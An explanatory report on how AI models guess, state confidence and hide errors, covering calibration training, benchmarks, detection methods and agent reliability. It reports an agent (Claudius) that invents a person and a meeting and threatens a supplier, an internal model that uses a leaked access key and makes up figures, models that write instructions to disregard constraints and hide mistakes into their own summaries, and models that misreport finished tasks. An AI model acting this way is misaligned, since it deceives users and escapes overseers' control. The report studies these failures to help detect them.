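The arithmetic is hard to dispute. It is less certain that grading is the main reason today's models bluff, since Kalai and colleagues did not test this by training a model under the new rules. Their scheme also treats all mistakes as equally bad, although for a business some are worse than others. They do answer the common objection that giving models a search engine solves the problem, by pointing out that the same scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive.

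### Rewarding accurate confidence

The experiment on small Qwen models supplies some of the missing evidence, because Damani and colleagues also trained a version with a different reward. After each problem the model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer at 90% earns 0 − 0.81 = −0.81.

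To see why accurate confidence pays best, take an answer with probability *p* of being right. The average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

so any gap between stated and true confidence costs its own square. With p = 0.7, stating 100% earns 0.40 on average, stating 90% earns 0.45 and stating 70% earns 0.49. The formula also closes a loophole. If the reward consisted of the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Under the full reward that trick earns nothing, while the most promising answer with accurate confidence earns p².

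| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Same kind of question as in training* | | | |
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| *Six unfamiliar sets of questions* | | | |
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
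| Reward for correctness and calibration | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On familiar questions, the new reward almost removed the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar ones, it roughly halved the error to 0.21, which is still about as bad as stating 90% confidence and being right 70% of the time. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Business questions are more likely to resemble the unfamiliar ones, since no developer has trained a model on a particular insurer's policy wording.

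Instructions alone helped much less. When the team told the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on familiar questions fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The experiment used one small model, so it gives little idea of how large the benefit would be in a leading commercial one. But it shows that developers can remove much of a model's overconfidence by changing the reward used to train it.

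### Putting a price on mistakes in the prompt

A company that buys access to a model can't change its training, but it can write a penalty for wrong answers into the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a prompt that asks for a confidence score, lists a few principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and sets payoffs of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The points aren't actually awarded and are only there to indicate how much caution the user wants. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p), which exceeds 0.4 when p is above 70%.

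The test used questions about obscure facts. Lower error rates prove little by themselves, because a model can cut its errors by refusing more or less at random. So whenever the model abstained, the researchers made it guess anyway and checked whether the guess was right. Per 1,000 questions, the results for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini were roughly these:

| GPT-5 mini | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Declined |
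|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 453 | 517 | 30 |
| I-CALM prompt | 364 | 200 | 436 |

Of the 436 questions the model declined, it would have got about 350 wrong and 86 right. Users lost 89 right answers and avoided 317 wrong ones, which is worthwhile wherever a mistake does more harm than a delay. Simply telling the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain was cruder, because it then answered only 29% of the questions and withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. With the same instruction, a small Llama model answered almost nothing.

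Even so, 36% of the answers GPT-5 mini gave under the I-CALM prompt were wrong. If the model's confidence had matched its accuracy and it had followed the payoffs, fewer than 30% would have been wrong. A simpler method, discarding the answers with the lowest stated confidence until the same number remained, left 32% wrong. I-CALM did better than this simpler method on the other two models in the main test, so a company would have to try both.

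### Whether the number follows the answer

A model's confidence should change when its answer changes, but not when only the wording does. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested both properties across 11 models and ten ways of estimating confidence, including asking the model directly. Earlier research had found that small changes to a prompt could shift confidence, but most of these methods gave fairly stable estimates when the researchers reworded the request or the model phrased the same answer differently.

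The more serious weakness was that confidence often barely changed when the meaning of the answer did. For example, a model asked when a supplier's contract expires might answer "March" with 85% confidence on one attempt and "September" with 85% on another. The two dates can't both be 85% likely, so at least one of those scores is far too high.

Ordinary measurements can miss whether a confidence score reflects the answer or only the difficulty of the question. Xia and colleagues simulated an estimator that looks only at how hard a question is and ignores the answer. Its calibration error was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83, both of which look excellent. Such a score would still help a manager decide which kinds of question need human review, but it would not help a reviewer tell whether a particular answer is wrong. The reviewer needs other evidence, such as a lookup or several independently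 generated answers.

### How often current models guess

Today's leading models differ widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, has measured this since November 2025 with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. Much like Kalai and colleagues, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes guessing to grading that doesn't penalize wrong answers, which pushes models to attempt every question. The benchmark's current version has 3,000 open questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. They test factual recall in subjects that include business, law, health and software.

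The firm's "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers and measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the remaining questions.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
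| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| LFM3-1.7B | Not stated | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. All the figures come from Artificial Analysis. The OpenAI figures are from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and those for Opus 5.5 and for Carbon at high effort are from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026). The rest are from the benchmark's own page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

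LFM3-1.7B is a tiny model with far less knowledge than the models near it in the table. It scores well because it rarely gives a definite answer, and a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would get a perfect score of 0%. On the previous version of the benchmark, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for the similarly tiny MiniCPM5-1B.

The 59% covers only the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer correctly, so reading it as the share of all answers that are wrong would be the opposite mistake. Those questions are comparatively few, because the model is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on this benchmark. For other models, the overall share of wrong answers can be calculated from published figures. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives both accuracy and hallucination rate for the two older models. For Fable 5.2, the page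 gives an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so about 12% of its answers were wrong.

| Per 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 390 | 490 | 120 | 81% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 160 | 220 | 620 | 26% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 790 | 120 | 90 | About 57% | 87% |

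Someone holding an answer from GPT-5 or from Claude 4.5 Haiku had almost the same chance that it was right, despite rates of 81% and 26%. Haiku's advantage was that it produced fewer than half as many wrong answers in total, because it declined most of the questions. Fable 5.2 still guesses more often than not when it doesn't know, but there is much less that it doesn't know. (The questions changed between the two years, so only the broad pattern is comparable.)

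The net score takes one point off for each wrong answer. In Kalai's formula, that penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, so answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. A law firm checking filing deadlines would want a much higher threshold, so the top-ranked model may not suit the firm.

These rates can change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is higher, at 59%, but the comparison is rough because Artificial Analysis changed the set of questions in October.

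Vendors also publish their own hallucination rates, which can be on a very different scale from other published rates. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch-day announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. The same model can have a rate of 2% on one test and 51% on another if the tests use different questions or denominators, so a buyer needs to know both for each test.

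### What "I am 90% sure" is worth

Without a record of how the model performs on similar work, a stated confidence of 90% may mean that the answer is more likely to be right than one the same model marked 60%, but it does not mean that nine in ten such answers are right. Even the comparison with 60% was unreliable for the Qwen model with an AUROC of 0.50, because its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

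It may be unclear whether a 90% confidence figure at the bottom of a memo applies to each claim or to the whole memo. If the memo makes 20 claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A single percentage for a long document is therefore close to meaningless, and it's better to ask for one beside each claim that matters.

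A company can find out what the number means by testing the model on its own finished work. The insurer could take 300 past questions about what its policies cover, all with settled answers, and put them to the model with exactly the prompt, documents and search tools that staff will use. The model states a confidence for each answer. Someone who can't see those numbers then marks the answers right or wrong. The result might look like this:

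| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 160 | 144 | 90% |
| 80–94% | 90 | 63 | 70% |
| Below 80% | 50 | 23 | 46% |

In this invented case, answers given with 90% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The insurer can now use the 70% figure when deciding which answers a person should check. The confidence scores also help rank answers by how likely they are to be right, with an AUROC of about 0.73. Checking every answer below 95% confidence would mean reading 140 answers and would catch 54 of the 70 errors. The other 16 errors had confidence scores of 95% or higher, so finding them requires a check that doesn't rely on the model's stated confidence.

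Each group needs enough answers to estimate its accuracy reliably. If a group has only 20 answers and 18 are right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. With 100 answers and 78 right, the range narrows to about 69–85%, which rules out 90%.

When the model abstains, the tester can also require a best guess, as Zong and colleagues did, to learn whether the model is withholding wrong answers or correct ones. Another useful addition is to substitute a wrong answer in some of the questions and ask the model how likely that answer is to be correct. If the percentage hardly drops, the model is probably basing its estimate on the question rather than the answer.

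The results hold only for that model, prompt and kind of question. A new test is needed when the questions change from coverage to fraud cases. It is also needed when the vendor updates the model, since OpenAI's rate of guessing changed by 41 points from one model to the next.

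## Measuring uncertainty without asking the model

Researchers have tried to find confident errors like the insurer's 16 by looking at the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, whether the model gives the same answer when asked again, whether other models agree, and the model's internal activations as it writes. Each method scores every answer, so AUROC applies here too.

### Token probabilities

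Some interfaces return the probability of each token along with the text. Multiplying them together penalises long answers, so researchers usually average the logarithms instead and often report the result as perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A perplexity of 1 means that every token had a probability of 100%. Higher values mean more uncertainty.

However, these probabilities cover the wording as well as the fact. Suppose a firm asks when a supplier's contract ends. The model might write "The contract ends in March" 40% of the time, "It expires in March" 35% of the time and just "March" the other 25%. Each answer looks doubtful, even though the model always gives the same date. Averaging the probabilities across a sentence can also hide doubt about the one word that matters. If the first four words of "The contract ends in March" have probabilities of 99% each and "March"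 has only 50%, the geometric mean is about 86%.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, found that perplexity had an AUROC of 0.81 on short trivia answers from Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B, but only 0.71 on long answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested average token probability on the same model with two sets of freely written answers and got AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.56, barely better than chance.

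Seeing the other likely tokens at each position helps measure a model's uncertainty. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the bank BNY, tested this on finance questions. For one question, the correct answer was 15 December 2022, and the model got only the year wrong. On that set of questions, a score built from token probabilities across ten answers rose from 0.62 to 0.72 when it used the three most likely tokens at each position instead of one. The interface for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returned only one token per position, although the researchers had requested five.

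### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Asking the same question several times can separate doubt about the wording from doubt about the fact. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced the best-known way to do this. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
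2. Group the answers by meaning. Another language model compares them, and two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "The contract ends in March" and "It expires in March" go into one group.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, and so on. If six answers are March, three are September and one is June, then

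H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0 nats, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30. This version needs only the text of the answers. The full version also weights the answers by their token probabilities, but the two performed about equally well.

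Across 30 combinations of tasks and open models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning.

Different answers aren't always a sign of error. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked when a television service began sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Their method treated these as different meanings and so flagged a correct answer. Pawar and colleagues included the question of how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, for which 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

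The method also takes a lot of computation on long documents. To check 21 short biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split them into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question, which required at least 450 extra answers.

Later results were weaker. Pawar and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62 on GPT-5.4 across seven sets of questions. The scores were low mainly because models often repeated their mistakes. Depending on the questions, 39% to 99% of the wrong answers came from cases where all the samples fell into a single group, which makes the entropy zero.

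Part of this failure probably comes from how the team grouped the samples. It used a numerical similarity measure with a cut-off, and two cheque amounts that differ by one digit look nearly identical on it. When the team scored the same samples by degree of similarity, without grouping them, the AUROC rose from about 0.5 to 0.77 on handwritten cheques and 0.75 on financial summaries. On the other five sets it stayed between 0.54 and 0.67, so better grouping would not solve the whole problem.

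### Disagreement between models

A model that is wrong in the same way every time may still disagree with other models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, a study led from MIT, turned this into a score. They measured the similarity of answers on a scale where 1 means the same, and computed

self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

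total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of the other models

The gap between total uncertainty and the model's self-disagreement is the uncertainty that checking the model's consistency would miss. If the model answers March every time, its self-disagreement is 0. If four other models give other months, and their answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to the March answers, total uncertainty is 0.7. The models don't have to judge one another's answers, which would be a different technique.

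The team took two answers from each of five small open models, to match the total of ten samples from one model. Total uncertainty beat self-disagreement on average in all ten sets of tasks, by up to 0.15. Even among the 5% of answers on which models were most consistent with themselves, models disagreed with each other more on wrong answers than on right ones.

The method did less well on two commercial models, both since superseded. On short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose from 0.53 to 0.58, which is still close to chance.

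Comparing models works best when a question has one right answer. Two good summaries of the same report can differ a lot, and that difference raises the uncertainty score. If the other models are less accurate, their mistakes can also make a correct answer look uncertain. Models can also share an error, especially if they were trained on similar data. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time, and found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. That is encouraging, but the test used trivia and science questions. Five models given the same outdated staff handbook will probably all repeat its mistakes.

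### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes each token, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate the chance of an error. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on answers already labelled right or wrong.

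Obeso and colleagues built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label such items in thousands of long answers as supported or unsupported, then trained the probes to predict the labels token by token. The probes read activations that the model already computes, so they add almost no computation. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 and a version that also slightly modified the model reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long answers.

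An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves a lot of work for a reviewer. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine items, the better probe caught 72% of the invented ones. Among 900 genuine items and 100 invented ones, it would flag 90 genuine items and 72 invented ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms. The labels were also imperfect. When the team planted known errors in text, its labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

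These probes can miss errors in which every item is real but the relation between them is wrong, such as a sentence that names a real director but puts her on the board of the wrong company. They may also work poorly when a model answers from supplied documents, as it often does in an office. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested two kinds of probe that scored 0.91 on general questions, and both scored about 0.47 on answers based on documents. (Their results also list 0.78 for a probe that compares ten samples, which contradicts their statement that no method exceeded 0.57.)

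They also found that some widely used tests make detectors look better than they are. On one test, a program that only compared the wording of the right and wrong answers scored 0.98 without using a model. A probe that scored 0.96 on that test fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

Misleading documents can make a model more confident in wrong answers. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, gave three open models questions along with short passages that another model had written to mislead them. Many answers that had been mostly right became mostly wrong. An uncertainty measure based on the models' token scores indicated more confidence in these wrong answers than in the earlier right ones, even though the passages conflicted with what the models had learned.

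Zhou and colleagues also trained probes, which scored between 0.70 and 0.83 and beat average token probability in eight of nine comparisons. But they tested the probes on questions without an added passage, so the results don't show that a probe would detect an error caused by a misleading document.

### Errors the model makes every time

These methods all miss errors that a model repeats every time. According to the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar warned about this when semantic entropy came out: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

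Tan and colleagues measured how much difference it makes. They sampled 15 more answers for each wrong one and counted the error as repeated only if all of them had the same meaning. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four open models and two sets of questions.

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
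| Probe on the model itself | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The semantic entropy result follows almost directly from the definition, because an answer that never varies has an entropy of zero. The drop for token probability and probes is more informative because the definition doesn't imply it. Adding a second model helped, though the method used a probe on that model's activations rather than a comparison of answers.

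Larger models made fewer errors that vary between samples, but the number of errors repeated across samples stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve, the remaining errors may increasingly be ones that repeated sampling can't find. This would fit the poor results for semantic entropy on GPT-5.4.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, used a stricter definition of a persistent error. The model had to stay wrong, without expressing any doubt, however they reworded the question, varied the instructions or changed the randomness. When the instructions required an answer, 36% of the errors by two small open models were persistent, and seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 34% of these on average. When some of the instructions allowed "I don't know", the persistent share fell to 4%, because the models now expressed doubt at least once on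 most of those questions. The detectors missed about half of the remaining persistent errors, although results varied widely between detectors, and those based on activations did best.

Letting a model express doubt is an easy first step, but catching the remaining errors requires comparing its output with an independent record.

### What a firm can use through an interface

A firm that only buys access to a model gets its text and sometimes token probabilities, but not the activations a probe needs. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on one open model worked almost as well on text from other open models, usually losing only 0.02–0.04 of AUROC. A firm could therefore run an open model, feed it the purchased model's answers and apply a probe there. However, the probes did worse on text from larger models, and the team did not test them on text from closed commercial models.

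The firm could also combine signals. Pawar and colleagues trained a classifier on token probabilities and the spread of repeated answers. It came first or tied for first in 11 of 26 comparisons and was within 0.05 of the best method in 20. However, each set had at most 200 questions, so the differences between the leading methods were often too small to be conclusive. The classifier needs labelled examples from the firm's own work, which the insurer would already have from testing stated confidence.

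The AUROCs in the table below come from different models and questions, so they give a rough idea of how well each method performs but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Measured AUROC | Extra cost per answer | Access needed | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.81 on short answers and 0.71 on long ones (Llama-3.3-70B) | None | Token probabilities, which some interfaces withhold or limit | Wrong facts that the model gives a high probability |
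| Semantic entropy | 0.79 on older open models, 0.48–0.62 on GPT-5.4 | About ten more answers, plus calls to compare them | Text only | Errors that the model repeats every time |
| Disagreement between models | 0.70 on GPT-4o, 0.58 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About ten answers, spread over several models | Text from several models, so other vendors may see the firm's data | Errors that the models share, including those from a faulty document |
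| Probes | 0.87–0.90 on invented items in long answers, about 0.47 on answers from documents | Almost none on the firm's own model, or one pass through an open model for purchased text | Activations, which the firm can get only from a model it runs itself | Wrong relations between real items, and many departures from a supplied document |

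## Whether models notice when a long task goes wrong

Detection methods that score single answers do not account for how an error in one answer affects later ones, as when an agent misreads an invoice and bases every later step on the misreading. A warning is most useful before the agent builds on the mistake, and often only the agent itself can give it.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance of getting all *n* steps right is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for 10 steps, 61% for 50 and 37% for 100. For a 90% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

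Self-correction can raise or lower these figures a lot. An agent that rechecks each step before moving on can fix errors, but like a human reviewer, it can also make correct steps wrong.

| Errors fixed | Correct steps spoiled | Chance of 100 correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 37% |
| 50% | None | 61% |
| 90% | None | 90% |
| 50% | 1% | 22% |

In the last row, the agent catches half of its mistakes but still does worse than an agent that never checks its work. Even a 0.5% rate of false corrections would cancel the benefit of fixing half the errors.

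Real errors are not independent. If the agent never fails on half of its tasks and is 98% reliable per step on the others, its average reliability per step is still 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks without an error. Earlier errors can also lead to later ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a plan and all the facts they needed, then had them carry out a long series of simple steps. Models made more mistakes when the text in front of them already contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned at length before each answer largely avoided it.

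Some mistakes produce an error message. If a program won't run, for example, the agent sees the error and can try again. But a payment system will accept a sum in the wrong currency without returning an error.

### Project Vend

In early 2025 Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let an agent nicknamed Claudius, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius was instructed to make a profit and had a notes tool, web search and a chat channel to its customers, according to Willison's *Project Vend*.

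On 31 March, Claudius referred to a deal with "Sarah", a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money* reports that the agent became suspicious when a real employee pointed this out, and threatened to find another supplier. It then claimed to have signed contracts in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next day it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

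Anthropic staff told Claudius that a language model could do none of this. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic tasked an AI with running a vending machine in its offices*, Claudius responded by trying to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then made up a meeting with that team in which someone told it that it had been modified, as an April Fools' joke, to think it was human. After that it went back to running the shop.

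Claudius did not find the error by itself, and the first person to correct it made matters worse. It recovered when it used the date as an excuse, which was also false. Anyone who had asked it afterwards what went wrong would have got a confident account of a meeting that never took place. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude stocked a fridge with metal cubes* quotes Anthropic's caution against generalising from this one example, and the model is now old.

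The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop mostly stopped losing money. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. With this outside information, it quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

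Adding a manager agent, Seymour Cash, helped much less. It was built on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had been chatting all night. In one celebratory message, Cash described an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents", when the business consisted of a few vending machines in three cities at most. Neither agent broke off the conversation as nonsense, and people had to give firmer instructions to stop the habit.

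In another incident, an engineer proposed a contract that would fix the price of onions for the following January. Both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Cash cancelled the plan at once. The newer model accepted the correction, a clear improvement on the argument about Sarah, but a person still had to know the law and point out the problem.

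### Self-correction without outside feedback

The best-known early test of self-correction is *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023). They asked models to solve problems, review their own answers and then improve them, without telling the models whether the answers were right. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had reported gains, but some had used the correct answers, which an office assistant doesn't have, to decide when the model should stop revising.

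Like the agent in the last row of the table, GPT-4 had few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil. Later work suggests that models can often correct a mistake but don't start looking for it. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier text. Fourteen open models without special training in reasoning corrected the error much more readily when it came from the user. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of the gap.

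Newer models get much of their strength from long reasoning, in which they often go back over earlier steps. This fits what Sinha and colleagues found, and it makes Huang's result a poor guide to how a 2026 model handles a maths problem. Huang's result is still relevant when the model is missing a fact. For example, rereading the sentence "The contract ends in March" gives the model no new evidence about the contract.

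### Agents predicting their own success

A company could ask an agent to estimate its chance of success before each task and send the doubtful ones to a person. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested such estimates in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* Every model was overconfident, although most predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. After seeing examples of their own failures, some models became less overconfident, but others didn't.

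*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' estimates of their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. This is surprising because an agent has far more information once it has finished the work. The agent may be swayed by its finished work, as a manager can be by a polished report. Agents gave the best-calibrated estimates when they were told to look for bugs instead of being asked whether they had succeeded.

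An agent's report that a task is "done" is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The estimate may still help rank tasks by risk, provided it is tested against past work, as a stated confidence needs to be.

### Training models to signal doubt

If models don't volunteer their doubts, developers can try to train them to do so. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this on factual questions, many of which require combining several facts. One version of the model states a confidence score after its answer. The other writes a special marker during its reasoning whenever it reaches a doubtful point.

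The reward for the confidence score used the same formula that Damani and colleagues had applied to small Qwen models. Before training, 88.5% of the wrong answers had a confidence above 50%. After training, only 3.2% did, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 24.5% to 27.4%. Asking the untrained model whether its answer was right reduced the overconfident share to 39.7% but barely improved calibration.

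With accuracy this low, a model could avoid overconfident errors by giving every answer a low confidence score. The average squared gap between confidence and result helps rule that out. In a separate evaluation, the trained model got 35.8% of its answers right. Stating 35.8% confidence every time would have produced an average squared gap of about 0.23, but the model's was 0.166, so its scores carried information about individual answers.

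The marker had its own scale of rewards:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If the chance of a right answer is *p*, the model scores an average of 5p − 2(1 − p), or 7p − 2, without the marker and 3.5p with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher average score whenever *p* is below about 57%. An extra penalty applied when the marker appeared more than twice, which discouraged overuse.

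Across six sets of questions, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%. Some of that gain probably came from format, because the share of responses that ended with a clear answer rose from 59% to nearly 100%. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%, which left about two in five without one, even though the model's training had penalised unmarked wrong answers.

Guo and colleagues then used both signals to decide when to search for documents. The model answered once, and if the signal triggered a search, it answered again using the results.

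| When the system searched | Share of questions searched | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 25.9% |
| Always | 100% | 28.4% |
| When the untrained model wrote the marker | 3.5% | 20.5% |
| When the trained model wrote the marker | 61.4% | 40.9% |
| When the trained model's confidence was low | 48.1% | 41.6% |

Searching every time helped on questions that combine several facts but lowered accuracy on simple trivia, where the retrieved text could displace an answer the model already had. Training also improved the answers themselves, so better timing accounts for only part of the gain. As the third row shows, the untrained model hardly ever flagged its doubts even though it was also instructed to, so a prompt alone may not have the same effect.

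The confidence score needed fewer searches, but it is available only once the answer is complete. In a 100-step task, a marker at step 3 would be more useful than a score at the end. The experiment covered only factual questions, so nobody knows yet whether the training carries over to such tasks. Guo and colleagues expect that coding and agent work may need several kinds of marker.

### Reports about conduct

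A model can also mislead about how it did the work, for example by claiming to have run a test that it skipped. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to add a "confession" after its answer, listing the instructions it was supposed to follow, whether it had met each one and where it was unsure. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, and admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the answer.

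On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations that it failed to admit is higher. A model can also confess only to faults it can recognise. An agent that misread dollars as euros, for example, could honestly report that it had followed every instruction.

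In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. All six concern unreleased research models or training runs, according to Constantin's (2026) *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*. In one, an internal model was asked about earnings figures. It searched public code for leaked access keys, found one and used it. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up. Right-or-wrong grading encourages this kind of guessing, and here the model guessed even after trying hard to find the real numbers.

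Two of the other incidents involve summaries that models write for themselves during long tasks. When a task exceeds the amount of text a model can process at once, the model writes a summary and continues from it. An unreleased model from OpenAI's Astra family added unauthorised instructions to 27 of these summaries, including some to disregard its constraints. During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to hide mistakes and to invent missing data without saying so. As with the misread invoice, later steps start from the flawed summary, but the added instructions also discourage the model from reporting the problem.

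*Why do models task game*, a study mainly of the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that models often misreport their work with nothing suspicious in their reasoning beforehand. A typical line of that reasoning is "Let me summarize what I've done." The study does not settle whether the model is deceiving anyone or following a habit that produces false summaries. Across many models, those that cheated more on agent tasks also made up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. This is only weak evidence of a general tendency, according to the study, but a buyer could still test models this way, since asking about a few imaginary tools takes much less work than auditing a hundred finished tasks.

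### When warnings disappear

Training can remove a warning without removing the behaviour it warns of. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without properly doing the task, such as writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't solve the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

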